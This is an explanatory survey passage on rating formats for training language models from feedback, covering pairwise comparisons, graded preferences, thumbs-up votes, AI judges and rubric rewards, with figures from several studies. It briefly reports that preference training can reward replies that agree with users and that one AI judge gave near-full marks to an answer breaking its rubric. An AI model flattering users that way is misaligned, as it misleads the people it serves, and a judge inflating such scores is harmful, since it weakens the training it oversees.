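None of these projects trained a language model on classical magnitude estimates of single answers. Whitfill and Slocum write that researchers have avoided cardinal feedback of any kind because they fear it would be noisy, poorly calibrated and mentally demanding. Studies of sentences partly support the first two concerns. Another obstacle is that standard training methods take comparisons as input, so a developer who collected magnitudes would have to decide how to convert them before finding out whether they helped.

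A fair experiment would have the same kinds of raters judge the same answers in each format, with equal working time rather than equal numbers of judgements. It would show competing answers together in every format, because seeing them side by side can improve judgements by itself. Researchers would need to assign prompts to raters at random before adjusting for the size of the numbers people use, or the adjustment could remove real differences in importance. They would also have to decide in advance on the reference answer and whether to use raw numbers or logarithms. Because the rewards would be in different units, they would need to tune β separately for each format.

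The most useful control would shuffle the preference strengths among pairs of answers judged by the same rater, while keeping the preferred answer in each pair. The loss and the overall distribution of strengths would also stay the same, so any advantage from training on the real data would have to come from matching each strength to the correct pair. Kaufmann and colleagues included a similar control with random strength rankings, but Whitfill and Slocum did not.

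The finished models would need a test with real trade-offs, such as a mix of medical questions and requests for polite letters, with errors counted separately for each. If measures of preference strength work as intended, the model trained on them should make fewer serious errors even if it wins no more comparisons overall. Each format would need several training runs, because the differences between losses in earlier experiments were often no larger than the differences between runs.

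## Developers' records of the formats they use

Developers had to choose rating formats long before anyone ran training experiments to compare them. Their papers reliably record which formats they used and what they noticed. But a developer who changes the format for a new model usually also changes the prompts, the raters and the amount of data, so it is hard to tell from the papers how another format would have performed.

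### The case for comparisons in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot movements. They did not present this as a measured result. They tested how the two formats affect learning by using a program in place of the human rater. The program either picked the clip with the higher true reward or gave each clip's exact total reward, which the reward model learned to predict using squared error.

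Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. The researchers think this is probably because rewards in the robot tasks vary greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to learn. In the games, they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoided the problem.

The program made no errors, so this result doesn't reflect how consistently people rate. It comes from applying squared error to targets of very uneven size. Raters can produce such targets when they give magnitude estimates, but not when they use a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment is therefore a better argument against training on raw magnitude estimates than against training on category ratings.

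Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for careless answers. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the score difference. This limits the loss from any single answer to ln 20, or about 3.0, whereas in the plain model the loss from a mistaken answer keeps growing with the score difference between the two clips.

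On most robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On one task they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Instructions, as well as format, can therefore affect how useful the answers are.

### Rankings and graded comparisons of text

OpenAI later applied this approach to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who ranked several outputs for the same prompt (four in the paper's illustration). The contractors also rated outputs from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on their rankings for 33,000 prompts.

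The main results are also preference rates. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Bansal and colleagues' reward models did better when the test used the same format as the training labels, so part of this lead may come from the format, but the format alone is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

Other projects asked raters how much better one output was than another. The table compares the formats. Its details on the text projects come mostly from a summary by Kagrecha and colleagues.

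| Project | Question | Steps | Ties | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games (2017) | Which clip is better? | 3 | Count half for each clip | Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers |
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Which summary is better, and by how much? | At least 5 | Left out | Bradley-Terry |
| OpenAI, WebGPT (2021) | Which answer is better, and by how much? | At least 5 | Count half for each answer | Bradley-Terry |
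| Anthropic (2022) | Which answer is better, and by how much? | 8 | Not offered | Bradley-Terry |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Which answer is better, and by how much? | 4 for the preferred answer | Weakest label is a near-tie | Bradley-Terry with a margin |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Which answer is better, and by how much? | At least 5 | Left out | Bradley-Terry without a margin |

For Llama 2, raters picked the better of two answers and then chose one of four labels for how much better it was. The resulting scale has seven steps if the weakest label counts as a midpoint.

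Meta removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3. That fits the NVIDIA experiment, in which the margin loss did no better than the plain one. The change is weak evidence by itself, though, because the two generations of Llama differ in much more than the loss.

### What happens to the grades

Four of the five projects that collected graded comparisons reduced them to win or loss, or to win, loss or tie. Suppose four raters compare two pairs of answers, using positive numbers when they prefer the first answer in a pair. They give one pair +3, +3, +3 and −1, and the other +1, +1, +1 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0. After the reduction, the first answer in each pair has a preference rate of 75%, so the reward model learns the same score difference of 1.10 for both pairs.

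The treatment of ties also affects the scores. If two raters prefer the first answer and two call it a tie, leaving out the ties gives a preference rate of 100% and no upper limit on the score difference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer, as WebGPT's developers did, gives a rate of 75% and a score difference of 1.10.

Kagrecha and colleagues' general formula for the other four text projects also lets a developer ignore weak preferences. In the second pair above, ignoring every preference of strength 1 leaves only the rating of −3. The reward model is then trained as if every rater preferred the second answer, although three of the four preferred the first. With one rater per pair, the same rule only removes pairs and can't reverse a preference.

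The standard loss uses only a winner and a loser, which is probably one reason for the reduction. Lambert's account of how developers buy data suggests another. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs about $500,000. Developers need their training code ready before the data arrives, because data that doesn't fit the existing process often becomes outdated. Switching to another format is therefore risky for a team whose code is written for winners and losers.

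Developers can still use information that they leave out of the reward model's loss. Lambert writes that they often keep ratings as metadata. In Anthropic's early interface, raters chose between two answers and could also add notes and rate the whole conversation. Such records can help a developer find careless raters or remove bad conversations.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users

According to Lambert, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) train a language model directly on single answers marked good or bad, so developers don't have to convert the clicks into comparisons.

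A user who clicks a button judges one answer to one prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt affects the result. If 90% of votes on recipes and 60% of votes on tax questions are positive, a tax answer with 70% approval may be good for its kind, and a recipe with 85% may be poor. Comparisons avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. A developer could subtract the average approval for each prompt, but this requires several votes per prompt, and users rarely ask exactly the same thing.

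Users also choose whether to vote. If 600 of 1,000 readers are satisfied with an answer, and 5% of them click thumbs-up while 2.5% of the other 400 click thumbs-down, the developer receives 30 positive votes and 10 negative ones. Approval is 75% among voters but 60% among all readers, and having more readers wouldn't correct the error. Paid raters judge every answer they receive, so their ratings don't have this bias.

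Some services ask users to choose between outputs instead. Lambert shows an example where ChatGPT offered him two replies with almost the same content, so a choice between them would have provided little information. The image generator Midjourney shows several images for each request, and the company trains on which ones users select. Choosing an image is part of using the service, so people have a reason to choose carefully.

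Most users click soon after reading, before they can know whether the answer helped. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, warn that people can prefer replies that agree with them, and that training on preferences can reward this agreement. In one of their studies, 159 people with experience giving advice judged replies to personal problems, considering both what the person asking would want now and what would help that person in the longer term.

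The raters expected one newly trained model to be more helpful in the longer term than the model it was based on, but rated the two nearly equally on immediate preference. A button that records a first reaction would probably have missed most of this difference. The ratings of longer-term help were predictions, because nobody followed up on the advice. The raters also saw more potential for harm in the new model's replies.

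### AI raters with separate scores or direct comparisons

Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use feedback from AI models. An AI judge can use the same formats as a person, and researchers can test its reliability cheaply by having it judge the same answers in several ways.

Kumar and colleagues had two language models, Gemma and Qwen, judge replies in two formats, using 300 requests for personal advice with six candidate replies each. The models assessed how comforting or challenging a reply was and how far it supported the advice seeker's own realistic decision. In one format, they scored each reply separately on these two dimensions. In the other, they compared each reply with a human-written reply to the same request.

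| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges on the direction of a pair | 0.746 | 0.877 |
| Correlation between judges within a request | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the majority of human rankings | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.73 |

Direct comparisons roughly halved the disagreement about pairs. Part of the improvement may come from averaging, since the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two separate scores would raise their correlation from 0.36 to 0.53, which is still well below 0.71.

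The result applies to the style of advice, not its quality. The two judges' separate quality scores already correlated at 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 between models. A judge may need a reference reply to decide how challenging a reply is, but not to decide whether it is clear or harmful.

More reliable judgements also made less difference to the trained model than the table might suggest. Kumar and colleagues trained a small language model to match the style of the human replies, using rewards from one format or the other. Its style suited the request in 32.2% of cases with direct comparisons and 30.1% with separate scores. With only three training runs per format and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, the gap could easily be due to chance.

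### Rubric scores as rewards

AI judges can also supply the reward directly, without a reward model trained on comparisons. In Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method, the judge reads a list of criteria written for the specific prompt and gives the answer a single rating, so the format is category scaling with more detailed instructions.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a small language model on medical questions. The judge's reward can be fractional. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the reward can be 4.4. The technique requires single-digit ratings, so the researchers used a five-point scale and also tried seven points.

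On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a test of answers about health, the model scored 0.263 after training with a five-point scale and 0.254 with a seven-point scale. It scored 0.266 before training, so neither scale improved its score. The paper gives no margins of error for the two trained scores, but other scores on the same questions have margins of about 0.02. The difference of 0.009 between the scales is smaller than that, so it is not evidence for either one.

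Replacing whole-number ratings with fractional ones had a larger effect. When there were two judges and training ignored answers on which they disagreed widely, the score on all the English questions rose from 0.295 to 0.364. The gain can't be attributed to the fractions alone, because the fractional version also gave more weight to the more confident judge, and the paper's settings list five points for fractional ratings and ten for whole numbers.

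The researchers also trained models on rewards from judges that compared two answers. The table shows scores on the same 1,000 questions.

| Judge | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.310 | 0.172 |

The format made little difference with two of the judges, but comparisons did much worse with the third. The paper contradicts itself on whether the judges saw the rubric when comparing answers, so the cause is unclear. Still, the results show that the best format for one AI judge may not be the best for another.

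The choice of judge affected scores even when the rubric and the rating task stayed the same. Scores on the English questions ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 across five judges. In further training runs with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model disagreed widely on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

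Training compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same prompt, so a judge that adds one point to every rating does no harm. Giving nearly full marks to an answer that violates the rubric is a problem, because training then only weakly favors answers that follow the rubric.
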